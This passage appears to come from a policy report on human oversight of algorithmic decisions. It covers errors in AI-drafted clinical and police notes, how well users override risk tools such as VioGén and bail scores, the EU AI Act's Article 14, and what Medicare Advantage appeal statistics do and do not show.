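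Doctors' own notes also contain errors. For *How accurate is the medical record?* (2020), Weiner and colleagues sent actors with hidden recorders to see American doctors, who did not know which patients were actors. In 105 visits, the doctors' notes included 181 findings that had not taken place, or about 1.7 per visit, and omitted 455 that should have been there. Nine in ten notes had at least one error. By comparison, a 25-sentence AI draft had roughly 0.4 unsupported sentences. The studies counted errors differently, so the comparison is rough, but replacing doctors' notes with AI drafts could plausibly reduce the number of errors.

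Whether it does depends partly on how carefully staff check the drafts. A draft may go into the file unchanged because it was perfect or because nobody read it, so edit rates alone cannot show how careful the checking was. Automation bias may also lead staff to miss the errors that remain. Ruth's social worker did edit her draft, so a count of edited notes would have included it as reviewed by a human.

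Checking also uses up the time the tools save, and the savings can be small. Lukac and colleagues, in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), randomly assigned 238 doctors at an American university health system to one of two tools or to neither. Doctors with one tool spent about 9.5 per cent less time on notes than the control group, while the other tool made no clear difference. A doctor who replayed each conversation to check the draft would lose far more time than either tool saved.

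In the United States the tools can also increase income, because insurers often pay more for a visit when the note documents more work or more illness. *Ambient AI scribes and the coding arms race* (2025), a policy brief in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*, cites a Virginia health system where doctors' billable work rose by 11 per cent and the number of serious long-term conditions documented per visit rose by 14 per cent after it adopted such a tool. Doctors may have been recording conditions they had previously left out. But an invented diagnosis would also raise income, and an insurer that checked the bill against the note would find that they matched. Weiner and colleagues also found 21 visits, documented without AI, in which the note justified a higher charge than the recording did.

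### Police reports

Axon, a large American maker of police body cameras, sells a tool called Draft One that turns a camera's audio into a draft report. The officer edits and signs the report, which prosecutors may use when deciding whether to bring charges. Such software can mistake background sound for part of the incident. In Heber City, Utah, a police department testing AI report-writing software got a draft in which an officer had turned into a frog, because the film *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. Anyone would catch that error, but a remark attributed to the wrong person in a crowded room would be much harder to spot.

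*No man's hand* (Adams and colleagues, 2024) reports that a randomised trial at a police department in New Hampshire found no time saving, although faster paperwork is the system's main selling point.

Draft One did not keep its first drafts, according to *Axon's Draft One is Designed to Defy Transparency* (2025) by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. An Axon manager said the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers. Suppose a police report says "He reached toward his waistband" and the video is unclear. If the officer typed that sentence, it is a witness's account of what he saw, but if the software wrote it, he may only have failed to delete it. Without the first draft, a defence lawyer cannot establish which happened, and after some months the officer may not know either.

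Under California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, a police report written wholly or partly with AI must carry a notice identifying the program, and the officer must sign to confirm that the contents are true. The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report. It must also keep an audit trail showing who used the software and which recordings the draft came from.

Police reports can be checked against the body-camera footage, an outside standard that Ruth's note lacked. But most American convictions come from guilty pleas, and a defendant may accept a deal before anyone has compared the report with the video. The camera may also have missed what the officer saw.

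### What to keep, and for how long

An original recording is the most useful safeguard because it can expose both invented statements and omissions. It would also make AI-assisted notes easier to correct than handwritten ones, which usually have no recording to check against, but a council loses this advantage if it deletes the audio.

Storing audio is cheap. Speech compressed to 32 kilobits a second takes up 14.4 megabytes an hour, so Newcastle's 6,000 hours a year would fill about 86 gigabytes. At 2 US cents per gigabyte a month, a common price for cloud storage, storing them would cost less than $2 a month. Video takes up much more space, but police departments already keep body-camera footage for other reasons.

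Keeping the recording poses a serious risk to privacy. Over an hour, Ruth might mention her neighbour's drinking or her son's debts, which a good note would leave out. A hacker could steal the recording, managers could use it to monitor staff, and people may say less if they know the council will keep their words. These are good reasons to restrict access and set a deletion date, but the date should depend on the decision. A 30-day limit counted from the visit had expired before Ruth received her refusal. The council could instead lock the recording, open it only if someone disputes the note, and delete it when the time for appeals has passed.

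First drafts raise fewer new privacy problems, since they contain little that isn't in the final record, and they take up almost no space. A council could compare them with final notes to see which kinds of errors its staff keep correcting, and report these to the vendor. But a draft cannot show whether an unchanged sentence is true. In Ruth's case, it would prove only that the software wrote the false sentence.

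Some tools link each sentence of a draft to the matching passage in the transcript or recording. Ruth's social worker could have used such a link to check the sentence about her daughter in a few seconds. Links help less with omissions, because the draft has no sentence to click on.

Labels do less, because if a council drafts every note with AI, labelling them all doesn't help a reviewer decide which sentences to doubt. A label may also be lost when someone copies a sentence into another document, as happened with the lunch club referral. A label is useful mainly if it prompts the reviewer to ask for the recording and the recording still exists.

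Ruth could have found the error in a minute if the council had sent her the note before scoring her request. This would have caught the false sentence before it spread, without keeping a recording for months. It would not work for everyone, because some people cannot read or follow a note, some will not risk annoying the person who decides on their care, and some will deny things that are true. A suspect cannot be allowed to rewrite a police report. But the council need not decide immediately who is right. It could keep the original sentence and add the dated objection beside it. Ruth's reviewer would then have seen that she disputed the sentence weeks before the refusal, when she had no decision to contest.

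## Overrides by the people who use the system

An error is easiest to correct before anyone acts on it, and at that point the user is usually the only person who can correct it. A user overrides the system by departing from its output in a particular case. A deployer that calls its system advisory relies on users to override the wrong outputs and accept the right ones.

### What an override needs

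Many users have the right to override the system but can hardly ever use it. To do so, they need authority, information that the system lacks, enough time, and no penalty for departing from the score.

Authority means that the user's decision takes effect. A recruiter has authority if they can interview an applicant whom the software marked "decline", but not if they can only report a doubt to head office.

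The need for extra information is easier to overlook. A recruiter who sees only the facts the formula used can disagree only about how to weigh them, and the formula at least weighs them consistently. A recruiter who opens Ines's CV learns that she held an earlier job title for five years, a fact missing from the formula's data. But extra information can mislead. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish case-specific facts that may help predict what a defendant will do, such as signs of remorse, from noise, such as the defendant's manner or the judge's own tiredness. A judge with a strong impression may not know whether it came from such facts or from noise.

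Users can override a system's errors only in the cases they have time to review. A recruiter who reads only the 200 applications that a hiring screen passes cannot override its mistakes about the 800 it rejects.

Even informal penalties can discourage people from overriding a system. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that American bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to their usual habits. The judges had the same powers throughout, but a visible mistake would have harmed them more before the election. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

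A recommendation can also reduce the blame a decision-maker faces for a mistake. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation made lenient bail 30 to 40 per cent more common in borderline cases, which is consistent with judges feeling less exposed to blame.

### Fifty overrides in a thousand cases

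Suppose a system makes yes-or-no recommendations in 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Users override 50 recommendations. If 30 of those overrides fix an error and 20 introduce one, 90 errors remain (100 − 30 + 20).

The override rate is 5 per cent, but it would be 5 per cent in all of these cases too:

| How well users choose their 50 overrides | Errors fixed | Correct results spoiled | Errors left |
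|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Right three times in five | 30 | 20 | 90 |
| Right half the time | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| No better than picking cases at random | 5 | 45 | 140 |

Overrides reduce the number of errors only if more than half of them are right. This is harder to achieve when the system is more accurate. Random overrides would be right one time in ten here, but only one time in fifty if the system's error rate fell to 2 per cent.

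The standard changes when one kind of error is worse than the other. If failing to protect a woman in danger is 20 times as bad as protecting a woman who is safe, a police officer should raise a low risk score whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. The officer would be right to make these overrides even if most of them turned out to be unnecessary.

An override corrects only one case. The system will keep making the same errors unless someone collects the overrides, looks for a pattern and changes the software.

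### Where VioGén's 95 per cent comes from

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner or former partner will abuse her again. An officer goes through a form with the woman and marks each of several dozen risk factors as present or absent. A formula adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five risk levels. Each level has its own protection measures, from an occasional discreet check to a guard on the woman's house. VioGén has used classical statistics, not machine learning.

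The most quoted fact about VioGén is that officers keep its automatic score in 95 per cent of cases. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, credits the figure to an audit by Eticas, an organisation that examines algorithms. But Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), made without access to the system, took the figure from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) also attributes it to a 2014 study. The figure is therefore at least twelve years old, and the Spanish interior ministry has made major changes to the system at least twice since 2014.

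Eticas also writes at one point that 95 per cent of officers leave the score unchanged. This is different from 95 per cent of scores being unchanged, which would be true even if every officer in Spain changed one score in twenty.

AlgorithmWatch and Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk*, a summary of the audit, both report that officers can raise a score by hand. Neither mentions a power to lower it, and Sanz Gallardo refers only to adjustments. If officers can only raise scores, they can correct the formula when it underrates a woman's risk but not when it exaggerates it. That restriction would be sensible when a missed danger can end in death, but it would also mean that the 95 per cent includes every case in which an officer thought the score was too high.

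The authority to raise a score did not help Itziar P., a psychologist in Castellón who reported her husband's threats in February 2018. She had recordings of him saying that they would all end up dead. The officer entered her answers and reported a low risk. A judge, relying partly on that assessment, refused to stop the husband from seeing their two young daughters, and seven months later he killed the girls. According to her lawyer, the ministry had not changed VioGén's forms to take proper account of children, as a European convention required.

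Such deaths are too rare to show how well officers use their discretion. The psychologist in charge of VioGén told AlgorithmWatch that about one woman in 10,000 is killed after reporting. Sanz Gallardo cites an analysis in which 55 of 247 women killed after a police assessment had a low or negligible rating. A low rating therefore does not mean a woman is safe, but the deaths don't show how an officer could have told those 55 women apart from the many others rated the same.

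Officers often lacked the conditions for a good override. In 2017 the Guardia Civil, one of Spain's national police forces, had 654 officers in its specialist teams for women and children, fewer than one per station. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers question the score less as their workload grows. If the same officer fills in the form and reviews the score, they will probably not catch their own misunderstanding of the interview.

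Changes to the formula could affect cases where officers had not overridden the score. In March 2019 the ministry added a second calculation, for the risk of a lethal attack, which can raise the score automatically. The number of high-risk cases almost doubled.

Another reform in 2025 produced VioGén 2. According to Sanz Gallardo, it abolished the "no risk" category, required officers to include contextual information in their interviews, and introduced personal protection plans and better coordination between agencies. The contextual information could give officers better grounds for an override. Abolishing "no risk" affects many women, since Eticas had reported that 45 per cent of cases received the lowest rating, but it may do little for those who only move up to "low". Sanz Gallardo gives no override rate for the new version.

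### IPIC and the written reason

Privacy International found that caseworkers using IPIC, the Home Office's immigration tool, have to write an explanation only when they reject a recommendation. Suppose a caseworker receives 60 recommendations a day, doubts six of them and needs five minutes to write each explanation. Rejecting those six would take half an hour longer than accepting them.

The Home Office replies that accepting a recommendation also takes some work, because the caseworker must still enter the action in the main casework system. But a caseworker can do that without examining the reasons for the action, so this safeguard is not evidence that anyone has checked the recommendation.

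Written reasons for rejections can show the people who maintain the rules where the rules go wrong. Requiring a reason for all 60 decisions would take five hours a day and produce a lot of copied text. The software could pick six recommendations at random and ask for a reason whether the caseworker accepts or rejects them. The total work would stay at half an hour, and rejecting a recommendation would be no more trouble than accepting it. However, the Home Office would lose most of the explanations it now gets for rejections. Eticas similarly recommended that officers using VioGén write a professional opinion to accompany the score.

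The Information Commissioner's Office does not appear to have published a decision on Privacy International's August 2025 complaint about IPIC. Its 2024 ruling on the tool concerned what the Home Office had to disclose, not whether caseworkers could realistically reject a recommendation.

### Bail judges with the same override rate

The best evidence that override rates reveal little comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; final version published in 2025). The study examined bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States who could override the recommendations of a points-based risk tool.

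The researchers wanted to separate a judge's skill from the judge's leniency. Suppose a judge releases 80 defendants out of 100, and 16 of them miss court or face a new arrest. The fair comparison is with the 80 defendants who had the lowest risk scores. If only 14 of those would have got into trouble, the judge's overrides have added two failures without freeing anyone extra. In symbols, the effect of judge *j*'s discretion is

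Δ = M(*j*) − M(*s*)

where M(*j*) is the misconduct rate among the people the judge released, and M(*s*) is the rate the tool would have produced by releasing the same number. A positive Δ means that the judge made things worse.

M(*s*) includes some people whom the judge detained, so their outcomes are missing. Because the city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, Angelova and her co-authors could estimate these outcomes using evidence from more lenient judges.

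On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The remaining 10 per cent beat the tool. Judges who beat the tool and judges who did worse overrode it at similar rates and for defendants with similar records, so a court that monitored only override rates could not have distinguished the two groups.

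The more and less skilled judges differed in how they used information that was not in the score. In a survey, the more skilled judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay. The less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

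The result depends heavily on the random assignment of judges, without which the same records would be compatible with anything from 0 to 98 per cent of judges doing worse than the tool. The study also assumes that judges should care only about misconduct, as the law required. It found similar results for several definitions of misconduct.

The judge in the Dane County trial did better than the formula, but that doesn't necessarily contradict this finding, because a formula can rank people well and still have its threshold in the wrong place. The trial tested the formula's own recommendations, including those for cash bail. Angelova and colleagues tested only how well the tool ranked defendants, because they made it release exactly as many people as each judge did.

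### A score without the current allegation

Discretion worked better in a Colorado county where social workers decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial there with 4,681 children over 17 months. Teams of about five workers discussed each report. For a randomly chosen group of families, they could also consult a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the child's chance of entering foster care within two years. A regression model calculated the score mainly from the household's past contact with child protection services.

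Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. If the score had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 7 times in 100. A combined index of harm, based on six kinds of hospital visit, also fell by a small amount, which was slightly less likely to arise by chance.

The teams achieved this by choosing better which high-scoring children to investigate, not by simply following the score. They investigated about the same share of families with the score as without it, and investigated high-scoring children no more often. When the teams did not have the score, the children with the top score whom they decided not to investigate went on to suffer far more harm than average, but when they had it, such children suffered only slightly more than average.

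A likely explanation is that the workers had information the model did not use, including the current allegation, which a team member had just read aloud. Meeting notes suggest that when the score summarised a family's history, workers paid more attention to what had changed and who was looking after the child. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases.

State law ruled out purely automatic decisions, so the trial randomised workers' access to the score rather than their freedom to override it. Grimon and Mills therefore simulated automatic decisions, using assumptions that favoured the algorithm. Workers with the score did slightly better than the simulation, but the difference could be due to chance. The trial is part of a research programme led by one of the tool's developers and a colleague, so a replication by an unconnected team would be valuable.

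Lee and colleagues describe a study of another child welfare hotline, where workers were less likely to follow a score when it was an incorrect estimate of risk, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. This suggests that workers with good information can override a score despite a modest obstacle.

### Saving overrides for the cases that matter

Some users can afford only a limited number of overrides. A caseworker who moves one household into scarce housing has one place fewer for the next. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, worked out how such a person should ration overrides. With τ cases left, including the present one, and *k* overrides, the caseworker should use one now if

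gain now ≥ V(τ − 1, *k*) − V(τ − 1, *k* − 1)

Here V is the greatest total benefit the caseworker can expect from the remaining cases. The right-hand side is the value of keeping the override for later.

Suppose a caseworker has two cases and can override the standard rule in only one of them. In half of all cases the rule is right and an override gains nothing. In the other half an override gains 10 points of benefit on average, so saving it for the second case is worth 5 points on average. If every useful override gains exactly 10 points, the caseworker should use it at the first opportunity, and the chance of an override in the first case is 50 per cent. Now suppose that nine in ten useful overrides gain 2 points and the tenth gains 82. The average is still 10, but a gain of 2 is less than the 5 points expected from waiting, so the caseworker should override the first case only if the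 gain is 82. The chance of an override in the first case falls to 5 per cent.

Pokharel and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of distributions, the best override rate depends on this pattern of gains and not on their size, so multiplying every gain by ten would not change it. A low rate may therefore mean either that users are deferring to the system or saving their overrides for emergencies. The model assumes that users can judge the gain correctly, but most of the bail judges could not.

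Records from homelessness services in St. Louis partly fit the model. Caseworkers departed from the usual pattern more often when places had recently become free, and most often on Mondays and early in the financial year. However, the researchers reconstructed this "standard rule" from past decisions, so the caseworkers were not overriding actual software. Staffing and intake schedules could also explain the timing.

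### Why the results differ

The social workers in Colorado knew a fact that was directly relevant to the decision but left out of the score. The bail judges also had extra information, but much of it was a poor guide to who would miss court, and most of the judges could not tell which parts were useful. The social workers also discussed each case as a team, which may have exposed weak reasons, although the trial could not test this.

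College advisers at Georgia State University were in a position more like the social workers'. They met students whom a predictive tool had flagged and learned about money or family problems that the university's data did not contain. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) estimated that about two in three of the advisers' actions plausibly drew on such knowledge. Their test can show that the actions were related to something outside the data, but not that the advisers chose well. The advisers were also deciding how to help students rather than whom to refuse.

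Overrides in hiring are probably closer to those in bail decisions. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who often overrode hiring recommendations made worse hires. Some of those managers may have been following hunches from interviews, which feel informative even when they aren't.

The college admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues cannot show whether officers were right to depart from a score, because selective admissions has no agreed measure of a right decision. Among the 14,305 applicants whom the two models scored differently, the more favourable score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The data rule out an effect much above one percentage point, but the score may still have had some influence on officers. Only about 4 per cent of these applicants were admitted, so a one-point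 effect would have raised their chances by about a quarter.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do harm. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies. His first premise is that they depend on people being able to catch an algorithm's mistakes. That is fair for policies whose main safeguard is a human decision-maker, but less depends on the user when a government also uses audits and appeals.

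The second premise is that people cannot do this reliably. Automation bias, the bail study and an experiment that Lee and colleagues cite support it. In that experiment, human monitors were less likely to step in when recommendations were least accurate. The child protection trial and the 10 per cent of judges who beat the tool count against it. The premise is therefore a reason not to assume that oversight works, but it does not hold in every case.

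Green's third premise is that oversight rules make flawed systems seem acceptable anyway. An agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, as UnitedHealth did in a similar way when it defended nH Predict. The agency can also blame that official when something goes wrong. Green concludes that oversight rules give a false sense of security and protect agencies and vendors from responsibility. Lee and colleagues accept this concern and warn against treating their own result as a general endorsement of human oversight.

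A defender of the rules can reply that removing them might be worse, because some agencies would abandon a bad algorithm but others might let it decide alone. Returning to unaided judgement can also do harm, since the children in the Colorado trial did worse when their social workers had no score. This is a good reason to keep a human decision-maker in many systems, but it does not refute the third premise, because an official's presence can prevent some errors and still make the remaining ones easier to excuse.

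Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and win approval through public review. A small council cannot run a trial with thousands of children, but it could plant known errors in a sample of test cases and count how many its staff catch. Green's argument is convincing against rules that only require a person to oversee the algorithm, but much weaker against rules that also require the agency to measure what that person corrects.

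### Article 14 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include tools for recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, and tools like VioGén that police use to assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime.

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the vendor, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular case, and to stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

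These duties cover authority well but the other conditions for a usable override less completely. Someone can understand a system's limits without having the information about a person that the system lacks. "Support" could include enough time, but the Act sets no minimum. Neither article forbids an employer from demanding reasons only for rejections or from marking down staff who override too often. Article 14 also does not require a test of whether overrides reduce errors.

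Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, including those for hiring, credit, benefits and policing. For AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

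Some simple tools may fall outside the Act altogether, because its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Sanz Gallardo treats VioGén as covered, though this is arguable because VioGén relies on a weighted formula. IPIC is outside the Act because the United Kingdom has left the EU, and its fixed rules might have excluded it anyway.

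## Appeals by the people affected

If the user does not catch an error, the person it harms may still catch it. An appeal is a request by or for that person to have a decision reviewed and changed. It usually comes after the decision has taken effect, so it comes later than an override. But the person appealing often knows facts that no user saw.

### What an appeal depends on

An appeal can correct an error only if several conditions hold. The person affected has to know that a decision was made, and preferably that software contributed to it. They need to know the reasons for the decision and the evidence behind them. They need enough time and money to appeal, and must be able to bear the stress. Someone with no stake in defending the decision has to review it. The result must also reach whoever maintains the system, or the next person with the same problem will have to win the same appeal.

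Ines and Ruth faced different obstacles to a successful appeal. Ines never learned that a hiring screen had misread her CV, so she had nothing specific to appeal against, and an independent tribunal would not have helped her. Ruth did appeal, but her file contained a false sentence that she had never seen. A notice that the council used software would probably not have helped her.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes two further ways an appeal can fail. The reviewer may have no published standard for deciding the appeal, or the organisation may admit a mistake without correcting it, as when a credit bureau accepts that a record is wrong but leaves it on file.

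### Seventeen reversals in a hundred denials

Most deployers publish nothing about their appeals, but Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to public Medicare, is an exception. Skilled nursing facilities provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. Most Medicare Advantage plans cover this care only if the insurer approves it in advance, which is called prior authorisation.

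*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (US HHS Office of Inspector General, 2026) studied prior authorization requests at 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers denied 12 per cent of the requests, with rates at individual companies ranging from 0.4 to 23 per cent. Patients and their doctors or hospitals appealed 18 per cent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of those they reconsidered.

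Of every 100 denials, then, insurers reversed about 17 and upheld 1 on appeal. Nobody appealed the other 82. If all 82 were correct, 17 of the 100 denials were wrong. If all 82 were wrong, the number was 99. In general, if people appeal a share *a* of denials and win a share *r* of those appeals, the share of wrong denials lies between

*a* × *r* and *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*)

assuming that the appeals themselves reached the right answer.

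The 95 per cent may not apply to the unappealed cases, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. A doctor is more likely to fight a denial that looks plainly wrong, so the unappealed denials would be more often justified. But the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal, and they may have had the strongest claims.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* also covers two more expensive kinds of care. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF, gives the denial and appeal rates for all three kinds of care. The last column applies the formula to those rates.

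| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed | Possible wrong denials per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17 to 99 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13 to 82 |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13 to 77 |

An insurer that reverses 95 per cent of appealed denials might be making fewer mistakes than one that reverses 36 per cent. Most denials are never appealed, so the reversal rates cannot show which insurer makes more mistakes, and the ranges of possible error rates overlap almost completely.

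Across all services, Medicare Advantage insurers decided nearly 53 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million of them, or 7.7 per cent, in whole or in part. People appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, up from 7.5 per cent in 2019, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of those, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Insurers therefore reversed about 380,000 denials, while more than 3.6 million were never appealed. These figures also don't show how many of the unappealed denials were wrong.

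KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 insurers denied 12 per cent of requests and reversed 67 per cent of appealed denials. The new figures cover only non-urgent requests at the six largest insurers, so they don't show that insurers became stricter. They also omit the number of appeals, so nobody can calculate a range from them. An insurer that reports reversing 0 per cent of denials need not disclose whether it rejected every appeal or received none.

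Even a successful appeal does not undo all the harm. The inspector general found that appeals over nursing facility care took six days on average and that 17 per cent took ten days or more, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* (2026). The patient usually spends that time in a hospital bed, and many plans charge members for each day there. A frail patient may also lose strength while waiting for therapy.

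### Why insurers reverse so many denials

The insurers' trade association, AHIP, objected that the inspector general had not looked at why insurers denied the requests. Some denials result from missing documents or an out-of-network provider, and the provider often supplies the missing information on appeal (quoted in Connole (2026), *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*). An insurer could then be right to deny a request at first and to approve it once the missing information arrives.

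This is a fair criticism, and KFF makes the same point about its own figures. But if missing papers are the main reason for reversals, AHIP would have to explain why appeals succeed for nearly every appealed nursing facility request but only about a third of those for long-term care hospitals. The explanation also matters less to the patient than to the insurer, because the patient still loses six days when nobody phones the hospital for a missing page.

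KFF suggests another reason insurers may reverse their own denials. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. If the reviewer disagrees with the insurer, this hurts the plan's star rating, which people use to compare plans. An insurer that expects few appeals may find it cheaper to grant nearly all of them than to risk losing before the reviewer. In that case, some of the 17 reversed denials may have been correct, and even the bottom of the range is uncertain.

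Automatic independent review probably helps patients who appeal. Medicare Advantage insurers, which face such review, reversed 67 per cent of appealed denials in 2025. Insurers that don't face it reversed 47 per cent in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43 per cent in the individual insurance marketplaces. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes insurers look harder at their own denials. The comparison is weak evidence because the three markets cover different people and services, but an independent reviewer may plausibly influence many cases without hearing them.

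That influence depends on the insurer having something to lose. Some of the star rating measures that reflect appeals are due to be removed, and AIR's *Medicare Advantage Fraud, Waste, and Abuse Policy Options* (2026) warns that this could make insurers less accountable for wrongful denials. However, CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, intends to keep monitoring or displaying some of the measures.

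Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, told Connole that insurers should have to explain each reversal. The explanation would show whether the denial was wrong from the start, resulted from a billing code error, or was reversed because the patient's condition changed. This would take little extra work, since the insurer has just reviewed the file, and it would settle much of the argument between AHIP and its critics.

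### Whether an algorithm was involved

The contractor naviHealth, which UnitedHealth owns, handled half of the nursing facility requests that the inspector general studied. It denied 14 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for insurers that did the work themselves and 9 per cent for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of naviHealth's denials on appeal. The figure at UnitedHealth was 99.7 per cent, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

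LeadingAge, which represents non-profit care providers, blames naviHealth's algorithm for denials. Its members lose income when insurers deny stays. The inspector general's published findings do not identify which denials involved an algorithm, so they neither confirm nor refute this claim. The company told Ross and Herman that its prediction tool "is not used to make coverage determinations". UnitedHealth also says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict, the tool in the *Lokken* lawsuit, for admission decisions a year before the month the inspector general studied, which counts against a simple link between that tool and the denials.

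High reversal rates also seem too widespread to be one contractor's fault. naviHealth handled half the requests and denied them at a higher rate, so it must have issued about 58 per cent of the denials. If patients appealed its denials as often as everyone else's, insurers must have reversed about 92 per cent of the other appealed denials to reach an average of 95. Something other than naviHealth's software must account for most of those reversals.

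### What would prove a decision wrong

To win an appeal, a person usually needs more than an explanation. Telling an applicant how many more years of experience she needed might not reveal that the software had recorded her experience incorrectly. Huang and Grote conclude that a decision-maker should show people the record and ask whether it is right.

Some popular methods for explaining models are even less useful for an appeal. LIME, for example, tests small changes to the facts about a person to estimate which ones pushed the score up or down. Suppose it shows that asking for a bigger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. That is odd enough to suggest a fault in the model, but the refusal could still be correct. Most models make some errors, and Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this kind of conflict between an explanation and common sense can show only that the model errs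 somewhere among cases like the applicant's.

People who appeal then look for evidence that should change the decision by the decision-maker's own standards. The clearest case is false data, if the true data would have produced a different result. A person can also present relevant facts that the system didn't use. If software flags a student's essay as cheating, her earlier drafts may clear her, even if the software analyzed the finished text as well as it could. But no model has estimated how much the drafts should count, so she has to persuade a person.

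Disagreement between equally good models is a less familiar kind of evidence. A bank that trains a model makes some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from, and different choices would have produced a different model with much the same accuracy. Suppose that of 100 such models, 60 would refuse a particular applicant and 40 would accept her. The right decision given her data is either yes or no. If it is yes, 60 of the models are wrong about her, and if it is no, 40 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong about her:

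chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share that accept, share that refuse)

Freiesleben and colleagues treat this as a reason to contest the decision. It is a weaker reason than false data, because the 40 per cent applies to a randomly chosen model and not to the refusal she received. If she should have been refused, the bank's decision was correct, however much the other models disagree. The disagreement still shows that her case was too close to leave to a single model, which is a good argument for a human review. This argument is less useful to people whom an official scored with a fixed points formula, because nobody trained rival models.

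### Letting people test the system

Freiesleben and colleagues, Huang and Grote, and Stewart all propose letting people submit altered versions of their own data to see how the score changes. In Stewart's example, a 58-year-old called Maria scores 0.42 on a hiring screen with a threshold of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference. Maria would not need to see the software's code, sue anyone or hire a lawyer.

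The main practical problem is the number of tests an applicant would have to run. Huang and Grote point out that she might still be rejected if only her race or only her sex were different, but get an interview if both were. To rule out discrimination, she therefore has to test combinations too. With *n* characteristics and one alternative for each, she needs 2ⁿ − 1 tests, or 31 for five characteristics and 63 for six. Stewart would allow 50 queries, partly because unlimited queries could let people copy the model or learn how to game it.

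Most people would also not know what to test. Huang and Grote suggest giving them a caseworker who knows the system and has seen earlier appeals, although they admit that this would be expensive. Deployers could cheat by programming the software to behave better during tests than in real use, as some carmakers did with emissions. To address this, Stewart proposes that regulators run unannounced tests. Someone like Ines would not need any of this, because she only needs to look once at the row of facts about her career.

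Stewart also collected 168 legal and regulatory disputes over algorithmic decisions from 19 countries. In the cases that had ended, people who obtained evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and people who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. Success included any settlement of $50,000 or more. All four people who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

These figures greatly overstate how much access to evidence would help an ordinary complainant. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and a judge may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong. Stewart acknowledges these problems and draws no causal conclusion. The classification is also a problem, because a case counted as having partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system, and plaintiffs who can do that have a better case almost by definition.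 One person classified all the cases, and only 11 of those without evidence had finished. The safest conclusion is that people rarely win in court without evidence, which is unsurprising but matters for laws that promise only an explanation.

### The Houston teachers

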